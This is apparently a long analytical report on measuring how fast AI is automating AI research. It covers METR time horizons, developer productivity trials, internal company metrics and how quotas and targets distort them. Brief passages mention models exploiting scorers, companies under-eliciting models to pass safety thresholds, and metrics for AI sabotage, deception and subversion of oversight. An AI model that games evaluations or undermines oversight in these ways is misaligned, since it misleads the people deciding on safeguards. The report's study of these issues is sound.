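Evaluators can reduce the problem by committing to a publication rule in advance. METR says it publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, but it warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record. In May 2026 the page listed three recent models without an estimate, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR attributes gaps to its limited capacity, but outsiders could not distinguish these from gaps caused by a company withholding access or an unfavorable result. Developers can also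 control what evaluators publish about unreleased models. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which still included all three conflicting estimates.

### The cost in time

An inflated time horizon brings forward the date at which models appear to reach a level of concern. If the true horizon is *H* and the measured one is *kH*, the formula for the time left becomes

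*D* × log₂(*L* / *kH*) = *D* × log₂(*L* / *H*) − *D* × log₂(*k*)

so the error in the date is *D* × log₂(*k*), where *D* is the doubling time. The level of concern *L* drops out. At 105 days per doubling, a horizon inflated by a factor of 2 brings the alarm 105 days too early. If *k* is below 1, its logarithm is negative and the alarm comes too late.

The table shows the formula's results for several values of *k*. The last two rows show how the other scoring rules would change the date if GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon were 11.3 hours.

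| Measured horizon | *k* | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true horizon | 0.5 | 105 days late |
| A quarter too long | 1.25 | 34 days early |
| Twice the true horizon | 2 | 105 days early |
| Sol, flagged runs left out | 6.3 | 278 days early |
| Sol, flagged runs counted as successes | 24 or more | At least 481 days early |

The choice of scoring rule could therefore move the alarm by more than a year, nearly four times the 126-day shift from the systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered.

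A small change in raw scores can greatly change the fitted horizon. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 75% of METR's tasks and GPT-5 at 70%, yet the fitted horizon for Opus was about twice as long. A developer who gained five points in that range through practice on similar tasks would have shifted the forecast by 105 days, the time one doubling takes at the current pace.

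Inflation that grows from one model to the next also distorts the trend. Suppose true horizons double every 150 days, or 2.43 times a year, while the inflation factor doubles once a year. Measured horizons would then double 3.43 times a year, or about every 106 days. Even if evaluators had measured today's horizon correctly, extrapolating from this trend would predict a tenfold increase in 353 days, when it would actually take 498.

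### Incentives to score high and low

High scores help companies market their models, since customers and investors use them to compare models. Inflated scores are likely to cause a false alarm, which may lead a company or government to impose costly safeguards too soon. After several false alarms, people may stop responding to them.

If crossing a threshold means delaying a release or paying for tighter security, a company has the opposite incentive, to score low. Its staff can lower the score without falsifying anything. They can run the model with basic agent software, stop it before it has finished, put little effort into finding out what it can do, or leave out the test on which it is most likely to cross the threshold. The likely result is a missed alarm, with *k* below 1.

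CodeSOTA reports a 12-point gap between scores with agent software (81%) and without it (69%). A company could advertise the higher score and compare the lower one with its safety threshold, and both figures would be accurate. Safety tests therefore require some effort to get the best from a model, even though the same effort can inflate an advertised score. METR checks whether agents had a large enough budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process, so that a low score does not simply reflect a run that ended too early.

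Both incentives can act on the same benchmark. OpenAI describes SWE-bench Verified as a standard metric in announcements of new models, and says that tracking progress in the same abilities is part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it could not rely on its own time horizon measurement, so it drew partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI. It concluded from these that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research. A developer in that position has an interest in reassuring the evaluator, though nothing suggests that OpenAI understated the results.

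Companies also have some discretion over when to say they have crossed a threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concluded from the company's policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The threshold requires a doubling of the overall pace that is plausibly attributable to AI, so Anthropic and Cotra could disagree in good faith. Burdensome duties could bias this kind of judgment, though the disagreement itself is not evidence of gaming.

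### When training for the test builds real ability

Training towards a benchmark can also make a model better at research. Developers train models on programming and machine-learning tasks largely because they want the models to do that work. A model that has practised writing fast kernels may do well on RE-Bench, and it can also write fast kernels for the company that trained it. The tasks developers target most heavily may be the ones that matter most for measuring AI research automation.

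This argument applies to only some of the distortions. Practice on similar tasks and better agent software can both produce useful abilities. A memorised answer does not help with a new problem, and selective reporting leaves the model unchanged. Exploiting a scorer takes some technical skill, but it does not give a company the faster program it wanted.

Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, give a rough idea of how much of a gain can be real. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, while others require details that the instructions omit. If only 70% of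 the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must be passing at least about a third of the broken ones.

But the broken tasks cannot account for most of the rise. In the worst case, the earlier model passed none of them and the later model passed them all. The share of sound tasks solved would still have risen by 39 points, from 33% (23.3 out of 70) to 72% (50.3 out of 70). Leaks could explain part of that gain. When OpenAI checked SWE-Bench Pro in February, it found fewer and milder leaks than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The rest of the gain could be real skill at this type of task, whether or not developers had trained for it.

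Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence that research ability is improving as fast as the scores. Epoch AI found an acceleration in its capability index, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. But if developers train heavily on code and mathematics, all three will rise even if research ability does not keep up. A rise in all three is convincing only if some of the tasks differ from those developers train on.

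Evaluators could separate real ability from distortion by writing new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones and keeping them from developers. Suppose a model gains 20 points over its predecessor on a public research-engineering test, 12 points on the new tasks and 5 points on research tasks of a different kind. About 8 of the 20 points are then specific to the public test and useless as a warning. Another 7 reflect skill at this type of engineering, which is useful as a warning if AI companies need a lot of it. The remaining 5 carry over to other research. Evaluators could also estimate *k* by dividing the model's horizon on the old tasks by its horizon on the new ones.

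Other comparisons would isolate particular distortions. Testing a model before and after repairing the scoring program would show how much of its score came from exploits. Testing several models with the same agent software, not tuned on the test tasks, would show how much of a model's lead came from its software. Outsiders could make both comparisons without access to a company's training data, but only for models they can use.

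The most direct evidence would come from people doing research with different models. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An improvement that existed only on benchmarks would not have produced this speed-up.

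However, a script's running time is easy to measure, so developers can readily train models on this kind of task. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The same randomised design could test research judgment if participants had to choose which experiments to run and METR judged those choices by the experiments' results. A speed-up on the script without a comparable improvement in those choices would mean the training had produced real engineering ability that did not extend to research judgment.

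## How field measures work and why they lag

Field measures lag because researchers have to adopt a model, reorganise their work around it and produce results before anyone can measure the effect.

### Fourteen metrics in four groups

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sort their 14 proposed metrics by collection method. Experimental metrics come from tests, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from monitoring daily research, and organisational metrics from records of staff, spending and permissions. The table shows where each metric falls on the causal chain and how feasible Chan and colleagues rate it. "Oversight" marks metrics about whether people can still check the work.

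| Group | Metric | What it records | Place in the chain | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI research skills | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Capability | High |
| Experimental | Comparison of teams | Results of people alone, AI alone and both together | Capability, uplift | Moderate |
| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Oversight | Low to moderate |
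| Experimental | Misalignment tests | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or exploit scoring | Oversight | High |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Pace | Moderate to high |
| Survey | Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | Adoption, uplift | High |
| Survey | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Adoption, oversight | Low to moderate |
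| Operational | Researcher time | Share of hours spent on each activity | Adoption, oversight | Moderate |
| Operational | Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output and when staff found them | Oversight | Low to moderate |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Oversight | Low to moderate |
| Organisational | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Adoption | Moderate to high |
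| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Compute for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Adoption | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Adoption | High |
| Organisational | Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Adoption, oversight | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues treat the tests of research skills as a leading indicator. They describe many of the other metrics as "lagging indicators", which show automation only after it has happened, when there may be much less room to intervene.

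The metrics may also barely move at the most important moment. Suppose AI systems do everything except set the direction of research, and this remaining human task keeps progress slow. Most of the metrics would already show heavy automation, so automating the last task could speed up progress dramatically but hardly change them.

### What the main measures record

A controlled trial randomly assigns tasks or people to work with AI or without it and compares the results. It is the most direct measure of uplift, because random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had easier tasks. It is also expensive, because it needs skilled participants. Chan and colleagues add that results are hard to compare over time, because each trial involves people of different ability.

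Surveys are cheap and can cover work that can't be studied in a randomised trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data, and these tasks raise speed more than value. Value is closer to what uplift means for AI research. Both figures are respondents' own estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a trial's results.

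Records of how researchers spend their time would show adoption of AI. Software could sort the activity on a researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from doing the research to directing AI systems as strong evidence of automation. But time records don't measure the quality of the work, and hours can also shift because a company changes its priorities.

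Field measures can also draw on records of the work. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats it as a soft upper bound on uplift because the transcripts leave out work people do without AI and include some tasks of little value.

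Epoch AI used a similar method on public data, the code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. This too is an upper bound on the time saved, but outsiders can calculate it without a company's permission.

Spending and compute records are further removed from individual researchers. A growing share of compute for internal AI agents, especially relative to the compute that serves customers, suggests that AI is doing more of the research. The capital share, which is compute costs divided by all research spending, should also rise as AI replaces human labour, but it can rise for other reasons. If a company spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on staff, its capital share is 70%. Doubling the compute budget to train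 a larger model raises the share to 82% without any automation. A breakdown of compute use would show whether the extra money went to training or to agents.

Headcount is probably the slowest of these measures. It might fall if AI let fewer people do the same research, but AI can first make each researcher more valuable, so a company could keep hiring until AI takes over the last tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues also suggest watching the spread of performance among researchers, which may widen earlier if some use AI much better than others.

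Companies have begun to publish some of these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Outsiders will need at least one more snapshot, taken the same way, before they can calculate a rate of change.

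### The parts of the lag

Five delays separate a new model from a published field measurement. The durations in this example are invented and add up to 180 days.

| Part | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Staff get access to the model and start using it | 30 |
| Integration | Teams learn what to delegate and change how they run and review work | 30 |
| Data | Staff finish enough tasks for an effect to stand out from noise | 60 |
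| Analysis | Analysts clean the data, check it and interpret it | 30 |
| Release | The company reviews, redacts and publishes the result | 30 |

If capability doubles every *D* days, a reading that is *t* days old understates current capability by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*). At a doubling time of 105 days, a 180-day delay is 1.7 doublings, so the reading understates the current time horizon by a factor of about 3.3. At the historical doubling time of 210 days, the same delay gave a factor of only 1.8. To keep the error that small at today's pace, the company would have to cut the delay to 90 days.

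During the first two delays, researchers are still adopting a model and learning to use it. The model has not yet sped up their work, so an accurate measure of uplift should show no gain. Results on current uplift are therefore late only by the 120 days of data collection, analysis and release, but the full 180-day delay matters to someone who wants to know what the newest model will soon make possible.

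Some measures are much faster than others. METR published its January transcript analysis on 17 February, and its survey in May, within weeks of the last responses. Companies already keep records of spending and compute, so the delay in those measures is mostly the time companies take to release them. Analysis can be slow even when the data exist. According to Lorica, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal benchmark results, compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

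For the public, the wait for release may be the longest part of the lag. METR could not publish its doubts about Anthropic's July models for sixteen weeks, slightly longer than one doubling time at the current pace. Such delays can leave well-informed outsiders behind. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, before METR estimated about 2.

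### METR's trials of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 developers through 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

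The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the perceived and measured effects is a strong argument for running trials.

The result was soon out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described it as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the method as promising for early warning. METR published the result promptly in July 2025, using data from February to June, but had no newer trial result until February 2026. By then the data were on average about ten months old. At the 2025 doubling time of 135 days, time horizons had grown roughly fivefold over those ten months. Many developers had already replaced the tools used in the trial by that winter, so the slowdown was evidence about older AI.

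For the follow-up, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and began collecting data in August 2025. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. The table gives the change in working time when developers were allowed to use AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
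| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, even with hundreds of tasks. METR thought developers had probably become faster, but considered its own figures very weak evidence of how much, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some would not take part in a study that barred them from using it on half their tasks. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

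Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, or 30% overall. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial because they would be the most painful to do without AI, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers could therefore predict to some extent where AI would help, and the missing tasks probably lowered the estimate. Still, 12% is a small gain, and the true speed-up could have been large only if the tasks developers held back were very different from those they submitted.

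Developers also often started an agent on one task and worked on another while it ran, so they could no longer say how long each task had taken. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the method as "now unreliable", half a year after METR had called it promising.

The trial failed because AI had become useful enough that people would not give it up, not because anyone had gamed it. The resulting bias hides uplift just as uplift grows. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions could bring some participants back, though the cost rises as AI improves. METR also considered assigning each developer to work with or without AI throughout. That would stop people from picking tasks, but it would deter even more of those who rely on AI and require more data to detect the same effect.

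Another option on METR's list was to give everyone the same fixed task. METR's later pilot with Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 did this and avoided the refusals, because everyone worked with AI. But comparing two models measures only the gain from one to the next. Estimating the total uplift would require multiplying a series of these gains, which would also compound their errors.

### From more code to more research

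Even a trustworthy measure of time saved on tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours a day coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. The researcher now does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours (16 of coding and four of meetings), so the overall speedup is 2.5 times.

This counts all the extra code as useful. If the researcher needs only as much code per meeting as before, the gain is smaller. Work that used to fill an eight-hour day, half coding and half meetings, would now take one hour of coding and four of meetings, so the gain is 8/5, or 1.6. The same fourfold speed-up on coding can therefore mean an uplift of 1.6 or 2.5, depending on how well extra code can substitute for other work.

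Kwa used the eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic to narrow this range, taking 2021 to 2024 as the baseline. In the simplest model, uplift is

*U* = *M*^*s*

where *M* is the increase in code output and *s* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *s* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa argues that the eightfold increase in code is evidence against a strict bottleneck, where thinking, discussion and waiting for experiments hold researchers back so much that more code hardly helps. Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instantaneous, a researcher who spent the whole day on the other work could only double it. That work would need only twice as much code, so researchers who used their time well would not produce eight times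 as much.

A more general model lets code replace other work to varying degrees. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is 0 for a strict bottleneck and rises as code becomes a better substitute. For each value of *σ*, Kwa calculated how much coding must have sped up to produce eight times the code, and the resulting uplift.

| *σ* | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
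|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift to that other work, and only an enormous speed-up in coding could explain how much code they produce. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up could explain the same output. Kwa rules out the first row as implausible, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. Time records like those Chan and colleagues propose could show which row is right.

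The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If other work also became 1.3 times as fast, the estimated uplift would rise to 3.2.

Relaxing the other assumptions lowers the estimate. If AI mainly speeds up low-stakes code, Kwa estimates an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83, while keeping the allowance for low-stakes code, gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

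Nate Rush, a co-author of that trial, thinks such corrections could undo the argument. If code is 1.5 times as long and half of it has very little value, the real increase is about 2.7-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's answer to the bottleneck objection also weakens, because a strict bottleneck would lead to wasted code if researchers enjoyed coding with AI or followed the company's habits. Kwa concedes that each of these effects is plausible, but doubts that they are large enough to bring uplift below 2. The eightfold figure is good evidence of a substantial uplift, but only Anthropic has the data needed to tell whether that uplift is nearer 1.6 or 3.

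An old reading of uplift is less misleading than an equally old reading of capability. In the same figures, code output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Someone relying on half-year-old figures in the spring of 2026 would have underestimated code output by a factor of 3.2, but uplift by a factor of only 1.8, because uplift grows with the square root of code output.

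### From faster researchers to a faster pace

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on acceleration. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

Kwa adopts a model by Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast. In Cotra's terms, research produces only the compute multipliers, and training compute supplies the rest of the progress. If training compute used to grow at between half and all of the multipliers' rate, as Cotra's estimates imply, models would improve 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast overall. Eight times the code therefore corresponds to an increase of at most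 about 50% in the pace of progress.

This also explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that it was "well short of" an AI-driven doubling of its overall pace while its researchers reported large gains. Under Greenblatt's model, doubling research speed alone requires an uplift of 3.5.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic to an uplift of 4 to 9 at first and perhaps 10 by October 2026. The increase comes from diminishing returns. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. At twice the pace, ideas become harder to find twice as quickly, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI has to make up the difference, so uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Progress could therefore be slowing even if a survey found a large but constant uplift.

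Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading and thinking. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because people have to coordinate and some work must happen in sequence. Anthropic staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models, which fits the estimate, but METR's first trial is a reason to give such reports little weight.

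The calculation is sensitive to changes in compute. It assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that only labour departed from its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. The table shows the uplift Anthropic would need under different assumptions.

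| Assumption | Uplift needed for multipliers to grow 2 to 3 times as fast |
|---|---|
| Labour and experiment compute matter equally; only labour speeds up | 4 to 9 |
| Greenblatt's weights; only labour speeds up | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Experiment compute rises by the same factor as labour | 2 to 3 |
| As in the first row, after months of faster depletion of ideas | Perhaps 10 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.8 fits the third row but is far below Cotra's 10. The two estimates describe different periods, and AI tools improved between spring and autumn. But by Kwa's formula, code alone would need to increase a hundredfold to produce an uplift of 10, so AI would also have to be speeding up much of the work outside coding. Alternatively, Anthropic may have expanded its experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues from the company's incentives rather than its accounts. METR is confident that faster growth in training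 compute was not the cause, but that does not show what happened to experiment compute.

Research could speed up a lot even if AI contributed only modestly. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI's own contribution would be only a doubling. Separating AI's contribution from that of compute requires knowing how much compute went to experiments, and Chan and colleagues rate that record as highly sensitive.

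## When field measures become targets

Most field measures are hard to fake because changing them takes real work or money. A company that wanted its headcount to suggest automation would have to lay off researchers. A developer who wanted to double a count of merged code changes would have to write twice as many and get them accepted. With many of these measures, the people being measured also have little at stake. For example, METR paid the developers in its trials by the hour, so they gained nothing by making AI look fast or slow.

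Neither protection is permanent. The people who can move a measure often don't pay for moving it, and a figure that nobody rewards now may later be used for bonuses or safety thresholds. Since 2025, several employers have set targets for AI use or for the output they expect from it, and researchers have studied how the numbers responded.

### Quotas for using AI

The best-measured case comes from outside the AI industry. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that gave its staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

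The order did get people started, and another 31% used the assistant for the first time in April. But 12% of active users stopped at exactly 200 queries, 95% submitted no more than 220, and activity surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and used a language model to sort them, finding that 31% were exact repeats or unrelated to work. The raw count therefore overstated real use by about 45%. They did not count reworded queries as repeats, so the true share of padding may be higher.

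In July the company halved the target. Its branches told staff about the change at different times, which let Gong and colleagues compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales staff sold 7% more. Anyone tracking adoption by query count would have reported a steep fall in AI use, even though useful queries hardly changed.

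Technology companies have had similar trouble with token counts. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked more than 85,000 colleagues by token use and awarded titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, 2026). Total use reached 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely estimated in *The Pulse* that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably pays much less. Meta engineers told Gergely that the top-ranked people produced throwaway work.

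A Microsoft engineer admitted to Gergely that they had used AI to prototype features and then thrown the prototypes away, for fear of being seen to use too little AI. At Salesforce, which expected staff to spend at least $170 a month on AI, developers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon employees ran AI on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. Amazon had told them the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but some believed managers were watching anyway.

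These accounts rest on interviews with a few employees, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The incentives have since begun to reverse. Meta's leaderboard was taken down, and Amazon has told engineers in new guidelines that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Microsoft moved to curb excessive use after finding some staff spending $10,000 to $28,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. Token counts at these companies could now fall even if automation does not.

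The token cases also cast doubt on one of the better-regarded field measures, the share of compute used by a company's internal AI agents. Staff can inflate this share at their employer's expense, so the apparent expense of faking it may not deter them. Tokens used for show look like any other internal use in the compute records, and Chan and colleagues note that wasteful computing can raise the capital share too.

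### A target for code changes

Merged code should be harder to inflate than usage, because a reviewer normally has to accept each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) merged per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

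He and colleagues looked for several signs of gaming. If developers had split their work into smaller pieces, pull requests should have shrunk, but the median grew from 35 to 61 lines. Routine maintenance grew no faster than the total, while bug fixes and new features grew faster. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output hardly changed when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer began using AI. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise.

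This is good evidence against crude gaming, such as a flood of trivial changes, but weaker evidence against subtler kinds, because AI may have made the code longer. Kwa corrects for this by dividing by 1.83, which reduces 61 lines to 33, about the same as before. Dividing by 2.6, the highest figure from METR's first trial, gives 23, a third less than before. In that case, developers could have split some of their work without it showing in the line counts.

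The argument from timing also has a gap. He and colleagues reason that people under pressure would have reacted soon after the announcement, but at the medical-device company people reacted as the deadline approached. Much of the software company's increase came in early 2026, among all developers at once and a few months before the target fell due. Better models arrived in the same period and may fully explain that increase, but the data cannot separate their effect from the deadline's.

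The flat revert share is the least reassuring check, because people revert a bad change only if someone notices it. Over the study, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review did much to make the count hard to fake, and it declined as the count rose. He et al. state that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

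The study's main estimate of AI's effect is a gain of 1.46 times, smaller than the headline rise of 2.09 times. The estimate compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, which removes the effect of anything all developers did in response to the target, including gaming. The headline figure could therefore overstate AI's contribution by as much as 43%, and an outsider who saw only that figure could not tell. The incentive was also fairly mild, since the goal applied to the whole organisation. A company that paid each developer per pull request might get a very different result.

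### How much code reaches users

A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

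| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = before) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI did not speed up as much, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Such a gap can open without anyone gaming the measure. A manager or regulator who relied on lines of code would have badly misjudged these developers even if none of them had cared about the count.

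The result also weakens Kwa's argument that the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic is evidence against a strict bottleneck. The GitHub developers wrote 17 times as many lines but made only 1.3 times as many releases, so a large rise in code can apparently coexist with a tight bottleneck. The comparison is loose because research code is useful for running experiments and may never appear in a release, and because a release counts once however much it contains.

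Counting releases may therefore understate the gain, but evidence from users does not suggest that it does so by much. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, the kind that matters most inside an AI company.

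### Surveys with something at stake

People can raise self-reported uplift just by changing their answers, without faking any work. Even honest answers tend to be too high. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR examined seven who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers in its first trial had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

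When a survey feeds into a safety decision, respondents face pressure to give low estimates of a model's abilities. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

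METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey was weak evidence. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey's opening line said that staff's answers would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied, and a heading described the abilities as ones "we don't expect to see". METR especially doubted that staff could judge the upper limits of a model they had barely used.

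Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Some had apparently been thinking of an easier threshold, and others had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, published in May, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% and one unknown.

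METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of outside evidence such as its own tests of the model. So this is not a documented case of gaming, but the procedure was lopsided because it followed up only on high answers. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question and answered too low, and the procedure would have missed them.

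METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. These changes would make a survey harder to bias, but staff would still know what their answers would be used for. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that researchers might play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. They suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run such surveys to a common standard. A company then couldn't choose the questions or follow-ups, but it could still let staff know which answer it preferred.

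### Which measures move most easily

The table ranks four kinds of field measure by how easily someone could move them without changing AI's real contribution.

| Measure, easiest to move first | Cheapest way to move it | Wait for a reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage and code counts | Run pointless queries, or pad and split code | Minutes to days |
| Self-reported uplift | Reword the question, or follow up only some answers | Weeks |
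| Finished releases | Publish trivial new versions | Months |
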